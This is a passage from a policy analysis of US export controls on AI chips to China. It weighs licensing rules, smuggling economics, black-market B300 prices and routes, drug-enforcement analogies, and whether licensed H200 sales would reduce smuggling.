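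South Korean chip companies are also affected, although South Korea isn't among the five countries. Under the January 2025 rule, a chip could ship without a licence if an approved packaging company confirmed that it had too few transistors to be an advanced AI chip. Samsung and five other Korean companies were among the 24 on the original approved list. The November rule sharply narrows this fast track for chips from designers in certain countries, which could hurt Samsung's contract manufacturing and Korean packagers, according to *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026). The fast track was a weakness if Chinese companies were using shell companies in third countries to place orders, but narrowing it could also delay chips that have nothing to do with AI.

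### Would buyers turn to Chinese chips?

Opponents of strict rules often argue that a buyer who can't get American chips will buy Chinese ones, leaving the United States with less business and less influence. A US-China Business Council survey offers limited support for this. According to *America's China Licensing Regime Now Helps Beijing* (2026), 82 percent of companies with delayed licences said a Chinese or other non-American supplier was ready to take the order. But those orders were for customers in China and covered many kinds of goods, so the figure is weak evidence about whether a data centre in Johor could replace 8,000 Nvidia chips.

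For now, Huawei would probably struggle to export many AI chips. Kessler told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 that year, and that most or all would go to customers in China. Bloomberg reported that September that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its leading chip in 2026. Even if it succeeded, Chinese demand would easily absorb them, since companies have asked BIS for permission to send 3.4 million American AI chips to Chinese buyers. Smuggling is further evidence of unmet demand, because Chinese companies would not pay smugglers for Nvidia chips if they could get enough good ones at home.

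The few known attempts to sell Chinese AI chips abroad have been small. In May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister announced a plan to install 3,000 Huawei chips by 2026, and her office withdrew the statement a day later. Those chips would have filled less than half of the example data centre. BIS had just warned that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips could violate US export rules, so a buyer that switched might lose access to American chips.

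This evidence is strongest for the next year or two. China's output is growing, and its government might subsidise exports to win influence even while its own companies are short of chips. Chinese cloud companies can also rent computing time to foreign customers without exporting chips. If American licences took long enough to get, a Malaysian start-up might accept worse hardware it could use immediately.

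CSIS argue that tracking requirements could also help chipmakers in Europe and Israel, which could present themselves as politically neutral. They compare the Chip Security Act to the Clipper chip, a 1990s US plan to build government-accessible encryption keys into consumer devices, which damaged American companies' reputations. They note that Spain, Portugal and Switzerland have cancelled or reconsidered purchases of the American F-35 fighter, partly because of concerns about US control of its software.

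Both comparisons show that foreign customers care about American control, but neither involves lost sales of AI chips. The Clipper chip would have let officials read private messages, whereas a location check reveals only roughly where a chip is. A European or Israeli alternative might also still need an American licence. According to Morrison Foerster, BIS has kept its worldwide controls on advanced chips made abroad with American technology. A French AI chip that TSMC made with American equipment could therefore need the same licence to enter Malaysia as one from Nvidia.

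### Can BIS make the checks cheaper for honest buyers?

Nvidia reported in early 2025 that large cloud companies accounted for about half of its data centre revenue. A trusted-buyer scheme covering only those few companies could therefore spare BIS from reviewing individual orders for a large part of the AI chip trade.

The November rule already does something like this by exempting companies with American headquarters, but the exemption gives them an advantage over local competitors. An American cloud company can equip a data centre in Johor immediately, while a Malaysian one next door may wait 90 days and lose up to 9 percent of the value of its servers. The Malaysian government is likely to see that as protectionism. BIS could reduce the unfairness by offering the same treatment to local companies that accept regular inspections and disclose their owners. CSIS recommends a similar voluntary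 scheme, in which companies that verify how they use their chips get access on simpler terms.

Reliable checks can also lead officials to approve sales they would otherwise refuse. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised two state-backed companies, G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia, to buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips each if they met strict security and reporting requirements. The department might have approved the sales without those requirements, since the administration also wanted the investment deals that came with them, but the requirements made the approvals easier to defend.

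Congress is also considering how to make licensing more predictable. A bill from Senators Kevin Cramer, a Republican, and Andy Kim, a Democrat, would require BIS to publish how its officers decide when to refuse a licence under a "presumption of denial". It would also require the Commerce Department to review the 2025 chip factory rule and report to Congress within 120 days. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the House version 43 to 1.

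One part of the bill could weaken enforcement. It would require "is informed" letters to go through the ordinary interagency process and end each one after 60 days unless BIS published the restriction. Companies would no longer face secret restrictions that last indefinitely. But BIS uses these letters to stop sales to a suspicious customer quickly and quietly, and the Megaspeed investigation has lasted far longer than 60 days. In that case, the bill would have forced BIS to reveal its suspicions or let the sales resume. Congress could avoid that by letting BIS renew a letter confidentially while an investigation was open, if the other agencies agreed.

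## Can enforcement keep pace with demand?

BIS could catch more smugglers every year and still fall behind, because Chinese companies' demand for AI chips keeps growing. AI models need more chips to process more tokens (units of text). Chinese models accounted for 32 percent of the world's token usage in March 2026, up from 5 percent a year earlier, according to a Morgan Stanley note cited in The Standard's *Prices of Nvidia's B300 server at US$1 million in China*.

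### What would count as keeping pace?

Enforcement could reduce the number of chips that smugglers deliver, shrink the share of China's computing power that those chips provide, or make them take longer to get and cost more. One of these measures can improve while another gets worse.

If smugglers delivered half as many chips as the year before but switched from H100s to B200s, China would get 14 percent more computing power from smuggling, because a B200 provides about 2.3 times as much as an H100. Smuggling's share of China's new computing power can also fall without better enforcement. Grunewald and Fist's median estimate is that smuggled chips provided 10 percent of the training computing power China added in 2024. If China's other sources tripled and smuggling stayed the same, that share would fall below 4 percent, although BIS had stopped no more chips than before.

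Price is the easiest of these to observe because sellers advertise it, but it is also the hardest to interpret, since it rises both when enforcement cuts supply and when demand grows.

### How seizures affect the price

A smuggler who loses some shipments has to charge more for the rest to break even. If each server costs C and officials seize a share s of them, the break-even price is C ÷ (1 − s). At a 10 percent seizure rate, revenue from nine servers has to cover the cost of ten, which takes a markup of about 11 percent. At a 50 percent seizure rate, the break-even price is twice the cost of a server.

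How far sales then fall depends on the elasticity of demand, which is roughly the percentage change in sales for each 1 percent change in price. Most estimates for illegal drugs are between 0 and −1. Nobody has a good estimate for smuggled chips, so the table uses −0.5 for buyers with few alternatives and −1.5 for buyers with good ones.

| Seizure rate | Markup needed to break even | Fall in deliveries (elasticity −0.5) | Fall in deliveries (elasticity −1.5) | Servers smugglers buy for every 100 before (elasticity −0.5) |
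|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11% | 5% | 15% | 105 |
| 25% | 33% | 13% | 35% | 115 |
| 50% | 100% | 29% | 65% | 141 |
| 75% | 300% | 50% | 88% | 200 |

When buyers have few alternatives, seizures make smugglers buy more servers, as the last column shows, because they replace most of what they lose. At a 50 percent seizure rate, they would buy 141 servers to deliver 71, and their customers would spend 41 percent more in total. *The Market for Illegal Goods* (Becker, Murphy and Grossman, 2006) shows that enforcement against a product with inelastic demand generally increases the resources that go into supplying it.

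Growing demand makes it much harder to limit smuggling. Suppose Chinese buyers wanted twice as many servers at any given price. With a price elasticity of demand of −0.5, the price would have to quadruple to keep deliveries from rising, so officials who had previously seized nothing would have to seize 75 percent of shipments. With an elasticity of −1.5, they would have to seize only 37 percent. Enforcement can therefore keep up more easily when buyers have alternatives to smuggled servers.

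Distributors can restrict supply more cheaply, without any seizures, by refusing suspicious orders. The model leaves this out and assumes smugglers can buy as many servers as they like at the normal price. When distributors refuse orders, the few smugglers who can still get servers charge whatever the keenest buyers will pay and keep the markup.

### What has happened to black-market prices?

In 2024, smuggled chips cost little more than legal ones. That was still roughly true in late 2025, when a server with eight of Nvidia's Blackwell B300 chips cost about 4 million yuan in China and $500,000 in the United States. The price gap has since grown much larger.

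The figures up to April come from the Reuters report in The Standard, and the June figure comes from a Financial Times report summarised in Tom's Hardware's *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown*. The later figures come from Downing (2026), *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*; Ferreira (2026), *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China*; and 方 (2026), *美封殺AI算力 輝達伺服器傳中國黑市炒至300萬美元*.

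| Date | Price of a B300 server in China | Multiple of the US price |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | 4 million yuan (about $570,000) | 1.1 |
| April 2026 | 7 million yuan ($1 million) | 1.8 |
| June 2026 | More than 8 million yuan ($1.1 million) | 2 |
| 9 November 2026 | $2.8 million | 5 |
| 26 November 2026 | Up to $3.4 million | 5 to 6 |
| 3 December 2026 | $3 million | 5.5 |

The multiples from April onwards, except Ferreira's, assume a US price of $550,000, which Reuters reported in April. The Financial Times put the US price at nearly $400,000, which would make the June multiple almost 3. Downing's headline calls the $2.8 million unit a rack, so that figure may not be strictly comparable.

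Four industry sources told Reuters that prices rose sharply after US prosecutors charged Wally Liaw, a co-founder of the server builder Supermicro, in March. Taiwan and Malaysia then opened their own investigations. Between late 2025 and April, the price rose 75 percent in China but only about 10 percent in the US, so something specific to China caused most of the increase there.

Growing demand may also have pushed up prices. The Standard reports that token usage at three Chinese AI developers rose as much as six- or sevenfold between December and early spring. Chinese customs also blocked licensed H200s, which sent buyers back to the black market. Even servers built around Nvidia's A100, launched in 2020, tripled in price to as much as 600,000 yuan.

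The biggest jump came between June and 9 November, before BIS released its rule on remote access and Southeast Asian sales. Some buyers may have expected the rule. Others may have been buying through overseas subsidiaries until BIS clarified its licence rules in May, as Quartz (2026) reported. If so, the clarification would have pushed some of them towards smugglers, but nobody has published figures on how many.

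Rental prices give a clearer view of the November rule. Rents for B300s inside China rose nearly 10 percent from mid-November to early December, according to 方. *B300 rental prices fall as Asia’s data centres look for US buyers* (Stan, 2026) reports that elsewhere, rents fell from $7.72 per chip per hour at the end of October to $7.19 on 24 November, based on an index from Liquid Compute, a New York startup. The startup's chief executive said that Asian data centres which had served Chinese companies now had spare capacity and were trying to sell it to Americans. A rule that cut Chinese customers off from foreign chips should produce this pattern, though some of the fall in the index may have come before the rule.

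The $3 million figure needs more caution because it is an asking price. Resellers in Shenzhen said B300 servers were out of stock and buyers had to settle for older chips. The price also makes little commercial sense for most buyers. At the US rental rate, eight chips running continuously would earn about $42,000 a month, so the server would take almost six years to pay for itself, excluding electricity costs.

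Even if buyers do pay $3 million, about 5.3 times the late 2025 price, smuggling may not have fallen. With an elasticity of −0.5, buyers would take 44 percent as many servers as at the old price. If underlying demand had grown 2.3 times since then, smugglers would still be delivering as many servers as before.

The high price also means that smugglers can lose most of their servers and still profit. A smuggler who bought five servers at $550,000 each and lost four would still make a $250,000 profit by selling the fifth for $3 million.

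### Do smugglers simply change routes?

Pressure on Southeast Asia has pushed some of the trade to Europe. Since late 2025, smugglers have been buying chips in Britain, France, Germany and Denmark and sending them to mainland China through Hong Kong, according to TechSpot's *Nvidia chip smugglers are now buying in Europe* (2026). None of these countries is on BIS's November list of five countries, so buyers there can generally get chips without a licence.

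The new European route is worse for smugglers than the Southeast Asian one, which could handle large servers for training AI models. The European route carries mostly individual chips that buyers have to build into working systems, and people in the trade described it as smaller and less reliable. It therefore seems to have replaced only part of the lost supply.

Similar shifts happened after Russia invaded Ukraine. Grunewald and Fist cite customs data showing that shipments of US chips from China to Russia rose from $51 million in 2021 to more than $570 million in 2022. Armenia, Georgia and Kazakhstan also imported far more from US chip companies. In a later case, an Indian pharmaceutical company reportedly sent Russia nearly 9,000 AI chips worth $300 million in six months. China now seems to be a transit country as well as a destination. A Shenzhen vendor quoted in *US moves to ‘close off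 indirect access’ as Nvidia B300s hit resale* (Stan, 2026) said he also sold Nvidia chips to Russians and Iranians.

Buyers may not need a foreign reseller. CBS News' *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips* (2026) identified at least two Nvidia customers in California with Chinese owners. Chinese ownership does not prove diversion, but a smuggler with an American company could buy servers without the scrutiny that a new Malaysian firm would now face.

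### What happened in other illegal markets?

Research on drug enforcement gives little reason to expect lasting results from seizures. Harold Pollack and Peter Reuter reviewed the evidence in *Does Tougher Enforcement Make Drugs More Expensive?* (2014) and found little sign that increasing the risk of arrest or seizure raises prices in established markets. In *Trafficking Networks and the Mexican Drug War* (2015), Melissa Dell found that local crackdowns in Mexico diverted drug traffic to other municipalities, along routes that a model of the road network could predict.

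Methamphetamine is a more relevant comparison for chips because its supply chain was concentrated. In 1995 US authorities shut down two major suppliers of the chemicals used to make it. Carlos Dobkin and Nancy Nicosia found in *The War on Drugs* (2009) that in California the drug's price tripled, its purity fell from 90 percent to 20 percent, and related hospital admissions fell by half. But the price was back to normal within four months, and purity and admissions had largely returned to their earlier levels within 18 months.

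Nearly nine months after the Supermicro arrest, black-market chip prices still had not come down, which compares well with the methamphetamine case. But demand for chips was growing much faster than demand for methamphetamine had, so the comparison can't show that enforcement worked better.

Export controls on Russia cut its imports of battlefield goods only slightly, but they made those goods more expensive. Researchers at the Bank of Finland found that the prices of export-controlled goods China sold to Russia rose about 87 percent between 2021 and 2024, compared with 9 percent for similar goods sold to other countries. A government with a fixed budget can buy less at those prices, even if most of the goods still arrive.

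### How chips differ from drugs

A drug smuggler can replace a seized load cheaply, because a kilogram of cocaine costs a small fraction as much in Colombia as in the United States, but a chip smuggler has to pay the full legal price for a replacement. In 2024 that price was most of what the customer paid, so each seizure was a large loss relative to the sale price. At late 2026 asking prices, the server costs less than a fifth of what the smuggler can charge, so the economics look more like those of cocaine smuggling.

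AI chips come from very few companies. Grunewald and Fist put Nvidia's share of the market at 80 to 95 percent. When a chip producer closes, a new one cannot start up in a remote area, as a drug producer can. Serial numbers also make recovered chips easier to trace than drugs.

The worldwide shortage strengthens this advantage, because Nvidia can refuse a questionable customer and sell the same chips to someone else. New B300 orders take 26 to 40 weeks to arrive, according to Stan. Nvidia has reportedly stopped shipping servers to four Southeast Asian countries, and Downing reports that it has imposed a 51 percent non-Chinese quota on overseas cloud partners. If supply catches up with demand, Nvidia will lose sales when it refuses customers.

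Other supposed weaknesses of smuggled chips matter less than they first appear to:

- **Size:** A server with eight chips weighs more than 100 kilograms, but smugglers can take it apart. In December 2025 The Information reported that DeepSeek had built a new model with thousands of chips that had entered China this way, according to China Money Network's *China’s AI Ambitions Test US Curbs on Nvidia Chips* (2026). Nvidia said it had seen no evidence of this and that it "seems far-fetched".
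- **Support:** Nvidia refuses to service diverted systems and calls building data centres with them a "dead-end". But GamersNexus' *THE NVIDIA AI GPU BLACK MARKET* (2025) found independent repair shops in China that salvage parts from broken banned chips. Such shops can probably keep individual cards running, though a cluster of thousands is a much bigger job.
- **Loss of value:** If a $550,000 server lost 30 percent of its value a year, a three-month delay would cost its owner about $41,000. In 2026, however, scarcity made even five-year-old chips more valuable, so a smuggler could have profited by holding on to them.

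### What would a blocked buyer do instead?

If officials seize an order of 2,400 of Nvidia's best chips on their way to a Chinese developer, the loss to China depends on what the developer does next.

| The buyer's next step | Computing power China loses |
|---|---|
| Orders from another smuggler | None, apart from the delay |
| Rents as many chips abroad | None at first, though US officials could later cut off access |
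| Buys Chinese chips that are in short supply | All of it, because another Chinese customer goes without |
| Buys 2,400 Chinese chips from a maker with spare capacity | Half to two-thirds |
| Goes without | All of it |

The "half to two-thirds" figure follows from Grunewald and Fist's 2025 estimate that the best banned chip was two to three times as powerful as the best Chinese one.

Until November, renting chips abroad was the easiest substitute for smuggling them. Michael Kratsios, a White House adviser, said in the summer of 2026 that the Chinese developer Moonshot AI had gained access to high-end Nvidia chips in Thailand. While Chinese companies could rent chips freely, stopping a shipment to China achieved much less than you would expect from the number of chips in it. The main benefit was that the chips stayed in places where officials might one day restrict access to them.

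BIS has now restricted much of this renting, and the Malaysian government has told 117 approved data centre projects to comply. Each intercepted shipment should therefore deprive China of more computing power, because Chinese companies can less easily rent a replacement. But the rule may also give smugglers new customers and new stock. According to Stan, sellers have offered thousands of B300s since the rule that were originally meant for data centres that rent to Chinese companies. China will lose the use of those chips if Americans buy them, but if front companies do, the rule will have replaced legal rentals with smuggling.

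Chinese chips are the more important substitute in the long run. In June, Huawei's output of its newest AI chip was still limited, so one developer's purchases mostly left fewer for other Chinese companies. That made intercepting smuggled chips unusually valuable. But Reuters has reported that Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance are moving their 2027 hardware budgets towards domestic chips. As Huawei's production grows, smuggling should become easier to reduce, though reducing it will matter less.

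Jensen Huang has said that keeping Nvidia out of China would surrender the market to Chinese products that can now do much of what Nvidia's chips do, according to Talking Points Memo's *Why Republicans Joining Dems in Pledges to Go After Chip Export Controls*. Black-market prices are evidence against his claim about the Chinese products, because few people would pay several times the US price for an Nvidia server if a Chinese one were nearly as good. His claim about surrendering the market is more plausible, because every smuggled chip that officials stop leaves a customer for Huawei. However, the Chinese government is already steering customers to Huawei by blocking legal imports.

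### Is partial enforcement worth the effort?

Sceptics can point out that Chinese developers keep releasing strong models despite four years of controls. Some of those models show traces of Blackwell chips, according to Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* (2026). If developers will pay almost any price and smugglers can always find another route, more enforcement mainly transfers money from Chinese AI companies to smugglers.

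Strong Chinese models are weaker evidence that export controls are failing than they seem. Signs that a developer used Blackwell chips do not show whether it smuggled them or rented them abroad, and a developer with a good model might have built a better one with more chips. DeepSeek's founder said in 2024 that money "has never been the problem for us" and that the problem was bans on chip shipments. His remark supports both sides, since it suggests that developers will pay high prices for chips and that the controls hold them back.

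Supporters of partial enforcement think it can be useful without stopping most chips. Training a large model takes thousands of similar chips linked by fast connections. Suppose a developer needs 10,000 chips and buys them through ten resellers, each of which sends 216 chips every 18 days, the pace of EarthMade's alleged shipments. The developer would have enough in about three months. If officials stopped half the shipments, it would take about six months, and the developer might have to fill the gaps with older chips. A three-month delay matters in an industry where companies release new models every few months.

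Seizures and arrests also encourage buyers to spread their chips among many small owners. Reuters' sources said that many Chinese technology companies avoid holding Nvidia hardware directly on their books for fear of US sanctions. Chips dispersed this way are harder to combine into one large cluster.

Scattered chips are still useful for inference, or running a finished model, because separate servers can answer separate users. Grunewald and Fist's median estimate is that smuggled chips provided 6 percent of the inference capacity China acquired in 2024. Scattered chips can also help with some stages of training, such as generating practice answers for a model to learn from. Partial enforcement would therefore do more to slow the largest training runs than to limit how widely Chinese companies or the military use AI.

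The case for tougher enforcement is strongest while Chinese chips are scarce and Nvidia has more orders than it can fill, because smugglers and their customers then struggle to replace the chips they lose. The case would be much weaker if either shortage ended, or if Chinese companies found another way to rent large clusters abroad.

### What data would settle the argument?

| Evidence | Would support the sceptics | Would support partial enforcement |
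|---|---|---|
| Number of chips delivered after a major arrest | Recovers within a few months | Stays low for a year or more |
| Prices that buyers actually pay | Rise and fall with US prices | Rise in China alone after enforcement |
| Delivery times | Stay at a few weeks | Lengthen to many months |
| Size of clusters with smuggled chips | Keeps growing | Shrinks, or stays far below American clusters |
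| What blocked buyers do | Find equivalent chips quickly | Wait, use weaker chips or cancel projects |

The biggest gap is the lack of price and quantity data for the same period. If the price rose from 4 million to 7 million yuan and sales fell by a quarter, the elasticity would be about −0.5. If sales fell by two-thirds, it would be about −2. Researchers would also have to account for growth in demand, perhaps by comparing B300 sales in China with sales in a country that faces no controls.

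Some of this evidence may already exist. Prosecutors have invoices from smuggling cases that show what buyers paid and how long they waited. A location verification system could count the registered chips that stopped responding after each arrest or rule change, although some would just be switched off. Intelligence agencies may know how large the clusters are. BIS could publish a price index and rough quarterly totals without revealing its sources.

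## Would licensed sales of weaker chips to China reduce smuggling?

Most of the other proposals would make smuggling harder. Licensed sales would instead give Chinese companies less reason to buy from smugglers.

A company that runs a chatbot doesn't need the best chip. If it could buy H200s from Nvidia at the ordinary price, it would get a warranty, repairs and software support that smuggled chips lack, and it wouldn't have to worry about US sanctions. Smugglers would then lose many of their largest customers, Nvidia would know who had bought each legal chip, and investigators could concentrate on a smaller trade in the most powerful chips.

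Jensen Huang usually defends the sales on grounds other than smuggling. In April 2026 he called giving up the Chinese market "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). But legal sales could protect Nvidia's market share without replacing any smuggled chips.

### What Nvidia has been allowed to sell

Nvidia designed the H20 for China to comply with the 2023 export rules. In April 2025 the Trump administration began requiring a licence for it, which stopped sales, and Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge. The administration reversed course in July. The next month Nvidia agreed to give the US government 15 percent of its revenue from H20 sales in China. By then Chinese officials were discouraging companies from buying the chip, and Nvidia sold only about $50 million worth in the quarter to October 2025.

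Trump also suggested in August 2025 that he might allow a version of Blackwell with 30 to 50 percent less performance. Nvidia was developing one, the B30A, but the White House reportedly ruled it out that November.

In December 2025 Trump said he would allow sales to China of the H200, which is far more powerful than the H20. BIS's January 2026 rule requires exporters to show, among other conditions, that the sales won't leave American customers short of chips and that banned parties can't use the chips remotely. The government collects its share of the sales with a 25 percent tariff on chips that pass through the United States, because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports.

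The Chinese government then became the main obstacle. Chinese customs blocked the H200s, and months after the approval, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed that Nvidia had not sold any to a Chinese company. The US government had approved ten buyers by May and later added more, but deliveries were still negligible in mid-July, according to *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026).

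Chinese officials relented slightly that summer. They told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could import limited numbers of H200s to train models, but wanted them to use Chinese chips first for inference. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) cites a report that approvals might total fewer than 200,000 chips.

ByteDance and Tencent received their first H200s in August. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that the US was understood to allow each approved company up to 100,000 chips, but that most had to stay outside the mainland. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* reports that most had to stay in Hong Kong, which doesn't have enough power to run them.

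AsiaOne reported that by early November about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong and several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. Running all 600,000 would take 750 megawatts before cooling, assuming 10 kilowatts for each eight-chip server, so the power shortage is plausible.

Nvidia's reported sales appear too small to account for the estimated stockpile of 600,000 chips. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips of the H200's generation to China in the quarter to 25 October, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia planned to charge about $27,000 per H200. At that price, $2.4 billion would buy about 89,000 chips, and 600,000 would cost $16.2 billion. Sales in the previous quarter were too small to make up the difference, at less than 1 percent of Nvidia's data centre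 revenue, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026). Nvidia may not yet have recorded all the stored chips as sales, or the stockpile estimate may be too high.

On 17 November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping licensed H200s to China and did not include any in its forecast. It did not explain why or say whether the halt was permanent.

US policy on Blackwell has changed less. The main Blackwell data centre chips remained off limits even after Xi Jinping made a state visit to Washington in September 2026 and met Trump again in Shenzhen in November. Trump still opposes selling them to China, and the AI OVERWATCH Act would write an 18-month ban into law. Senator Tim Scott said that if advanced chips were going to China, "that door must be slammed shut" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*).

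Chinese companies can still buy some weaker chips. The most important is the RTX Pro 5500, a workstation card. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than three million of them, worth over $35 billion, according to BNN Bloomberg's *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026).

### Which legal chips could replace smuggled ones?

The table compares the legal chips with smuggled ones. Computing speed is in trillions of 16-bit operations per second. Memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can read its memory, is in terabytes per second.

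| Chip | Computing speed | Memory bandwidth | Price per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20, licensed | 148 | 4.0 | About $12,000 (2024) |
| RTX Pro 5500, legal | Up to 300 | About 1.4 to 1.8 | $11,400 |
| H200, licensed | 989 | 4.8 | About $27,000 |
| H200, black market | 989 | 4.8 | About $107,000 (October 2026) |
| B300, black market | About 2,250 | 8.0 | About $375,000 (December 2026) |

Each black-market price is the asking price for an eight-chip server divided by eight, so it includes a share of the rest of the machine. The RTX Pro 5500's speed is the most a chip can have without reaching BIS's basic threshold of 4,800, and its bandwidth is estimated from similar cards. The card has 84 gigabytes of memory and is weaker than the H200 and B300, according to HardverFokusz.hu's *Milliárdos Nvidia-rendelés Kínából* (2026).

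A licensed H200 offers about six times as much computing speed per dollar as a black-market B300. Even if Nvidia added the full 25 percent tariff to the price, the H200 would still be a much better deal for most buyers. Whether it could replace a B300 depends on how they plan to use it.

**Training** depends mostly on computing speed. If 10,000 H200s could train a model in 14 days, 10,000 B300s would take about 6 days and 10,000 H20s about 94, assuming all three ran equally efficiently. A developer could match the B300s by buying about 2.3 times as many H200s, though it would need more power and networking equipment. Matching them with H20s would take 15 times as many chips, which is rarely practical. The RTX Pro 5500 is a poor choice for large training runs because Nvidia did not design it for big clusters.

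**Inference** often depends more on memory bandwidth. To produce each token for a single user, a chip has to read the part of the model it is using. If that part is 70 gigabytes, an H20 can read it at most 57 times a second, an H200 69 times and a B300 114 times. The H20 is therefore 83 percent as fast as the H200 at this task, although it has only 15 percent of the computing speed. The H20 falls further behind when serving many users at once, because a chip can share each reading among them and computing speed matters more.

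The H200 could replace smuggled chips for most purposes, the H20 mainly for inference, and the RTX Pro 5500 for smaller models. Rising prices for the smuggled RTX 6000 Pro, a restricted workstation card, are some evidence of demand for that last kind of substitute. According to Tom's Hardware, the card's price rose from about 50,000 yuan at the start of 2026 to as much as 130,000 yuan by June. A legal RTX Pro 5500 would be cheaper, at $11,400, or about 80,000 yuan.

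Supply is the problem. Chinese customers have ordered more than six million RTX Pro 5500s, but Nvidia has told partners they might get only 5 to 10 percent of what they asked for. Chinese buyers expect only tens of thousands of the cards by early 2027, according to Radar Digital's *Nvidia* (2026).

### What happened when the rules changed?

If legal chips replace smuggled ones, smuggling should increase after a ban and decrease after an approval.

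| Period | Change in legal supply | Smuggling and black-market prices | What else changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| April to July 2025 | US stops H20 sales | At least $1 billion worth of banned chips reach China in three months; B200 servers sell for about 50% more than in the US | B200 is new; DeepSeek's success has raised demand |
| July to December 2025 | US allows the H20 again; Chinese officials discourage purchases | Distributors report a drop in black-market sales; B300 servers later cost about 10% more than in the US | More Blackwell servers become available worldwide |
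| January to June 2026 | US allows the H200; Chinese customs block it | B300 server price doubles to over 8 million yuan | Supermicro indictment; investigations in Taiwan and Malaysia; rapid growth in AI use |
| August to early November 2026 | Some large companies receive about 10,000 H200s each | H200 server price reaches 6 million yuan, triple the year before; Blackwell servers exceed 20 million | BIS has clarified its rules on Chinese subsidiaries abroad; demand keeps growing |
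| After 17 November 2026 | Nvidia has stopped H200 shipments | Sellers ask $3 million or more for a B300 server | New US rule on remote access and Southeast Asia |

The 2025 smuggling figures come from a Financial Times investigation published that July. Its findings fit the substitution argument best. Chinese buyers turned to banned chips after losing access to the H20, and distributors said black-market sales fell noticeably when the US government announced it would allow H20 sales again. But buyers may only have been waiting to see what would happen, and they never got many H20s.

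The 2026 figures are weak evidence for or against the argument that licensed sales reduce smuggling. Black-market prices rose fastest after the US government had approved the H200, which seems to contradict the argument, but very few of the approved chips reached buyers. Sellers could not ask roughly $107,000 for an H200 if any Chinese company could order one from Nvidia for $27,000. Tighter enforcement and growing demand also pushed prices up, so nobody can isolate the effect of the approvals.

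A better test is 2024, when Nvidia could sell the H20 in China without a licence. Analysts expected Nvidia to deliver more than a million H20s there that year. Yet Grunewald and Fist's median estimate is that smugglers brought in 140,000 chips more powerful than the H20 that year, so plentiful legal chips did not end smuggling. They may have limited it, since black-market prices were low, but a low risk of getting caught could also explain those prices.

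Some buyers will want the best chips even if they can legally buy weaker ones. Political Wire's *Top Nvidia Chips Are Still Being Sold in China* (2026) quotes a Washington Post report that in November 2026 sellers at a Shenzhen electronics market were openly offering banned Nvidia chips, a few miles from where Trump had just met Xi. Liu's *Nvidia's Powerful B300 Chips Spotted on Chinese State-Owned Network* reports that Lava, an Israeli security firm, found 32 B300s through monitoring systems linked to the network of China Telecom, a state-owned company. Those chips amount to only four servers and may belong to a China Telecom customer, but Nvidia could not legally sell any chip in China that matches them.

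### Would China end up with less computing power?

Legal sales could reduce smuggling and still leave China with more computing power. Suppose Nvidia legally sells China 100,000 chips, each half as capable as the best smuggled chip. Together they provide as much computing power as 50,000 of the best smuggled chips. If the buyers would otherwise have bought 20,000 of those smuggled chips, China still gains the equivalent of 30,000.

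| Smuggled top chips displaced | Displaced per 100 legal chips | China's net gain, in top chips |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50,000 |
| 20,000 | 20 | 30,000 |
| 50,000 | 50 | 0 |
| 60,000 | 60 | −10,000 |

If Nvidia sells China N legal chips, each with a fraction r of a top chip's capability, and each displaces d smuggled top chips on average, China's net gain is equivalent to N × (r − d) top chips. The gain is zero when d equals r. For example, if a legal chip has half the capability of a top chip, every two legal chips would have to displace one smuggled chip for China to gain nothing.

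The number of smuggled chips that licensed sales must displace to leave China no better off depends on the task. An H200 has about 44 percent of a B300's computing speed, so 100 licensed H200s would have to displace about 44 smuggled B300s for training. An H200 has 60 percent of a B300's memory bandwidth, so the figure for inference could be as high as 60. For 100 H20s, the figures would be about 7 for training and up to 50 for inference. Weaker chips have to displace fewer smuggled ones to break even, but buyers are also less likely to accept them as replacements.

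Legal sales also can't displace more chips than smugglers would otherwise deliver. BIS has approved exports of 879,868 AI chips to China. If all of them were H200s and reached their buyers, they would have the training power of about 387,000 B300s. Even if these sales ended smuggling that would otherwise have delivered 140,000 B300s, China would still gain the equivalent of 247,000. The net effect could be zero only if smugglers would have delivered 387,000 B300s, nearly three times as many chips as Grunewald and Fist's median estimate for 2024. The orders for RTX Pro 5500s are larger still, so most of those cards could not replace smuggled chips either.

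Legal sales would add less to China's computing power if the chips replaced not only smuggled chips but also those that Chinese companies rent abroad or buy from Huawei. But as long as Huawei's best chips are scarce, another Chinese company will probably buy any that an H200 customer doesn't.

The effect of legal sales on smuggling also depends on how profitable smuggling is. A smuggler who spends $550,000 on a B300 server and sells it for $3 million makes $2.45 million. Even if legal H200s drove the price down to $1 million, the smuggler would still make $450,000. Smugglers would earn less, but they might deliver just as many servers, because other buyers would take any that ByteDance no longer wanted. In late 2025, when a B300 server cost only about $70,000 more in China than in the United States, a much smaller fall in price could have made smuggling unprofitable. Legal sales are therefore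 more likely to displace smuggled chips when enforcement has raised smugglers' costs and shortages have not pushed prices far above those costs.

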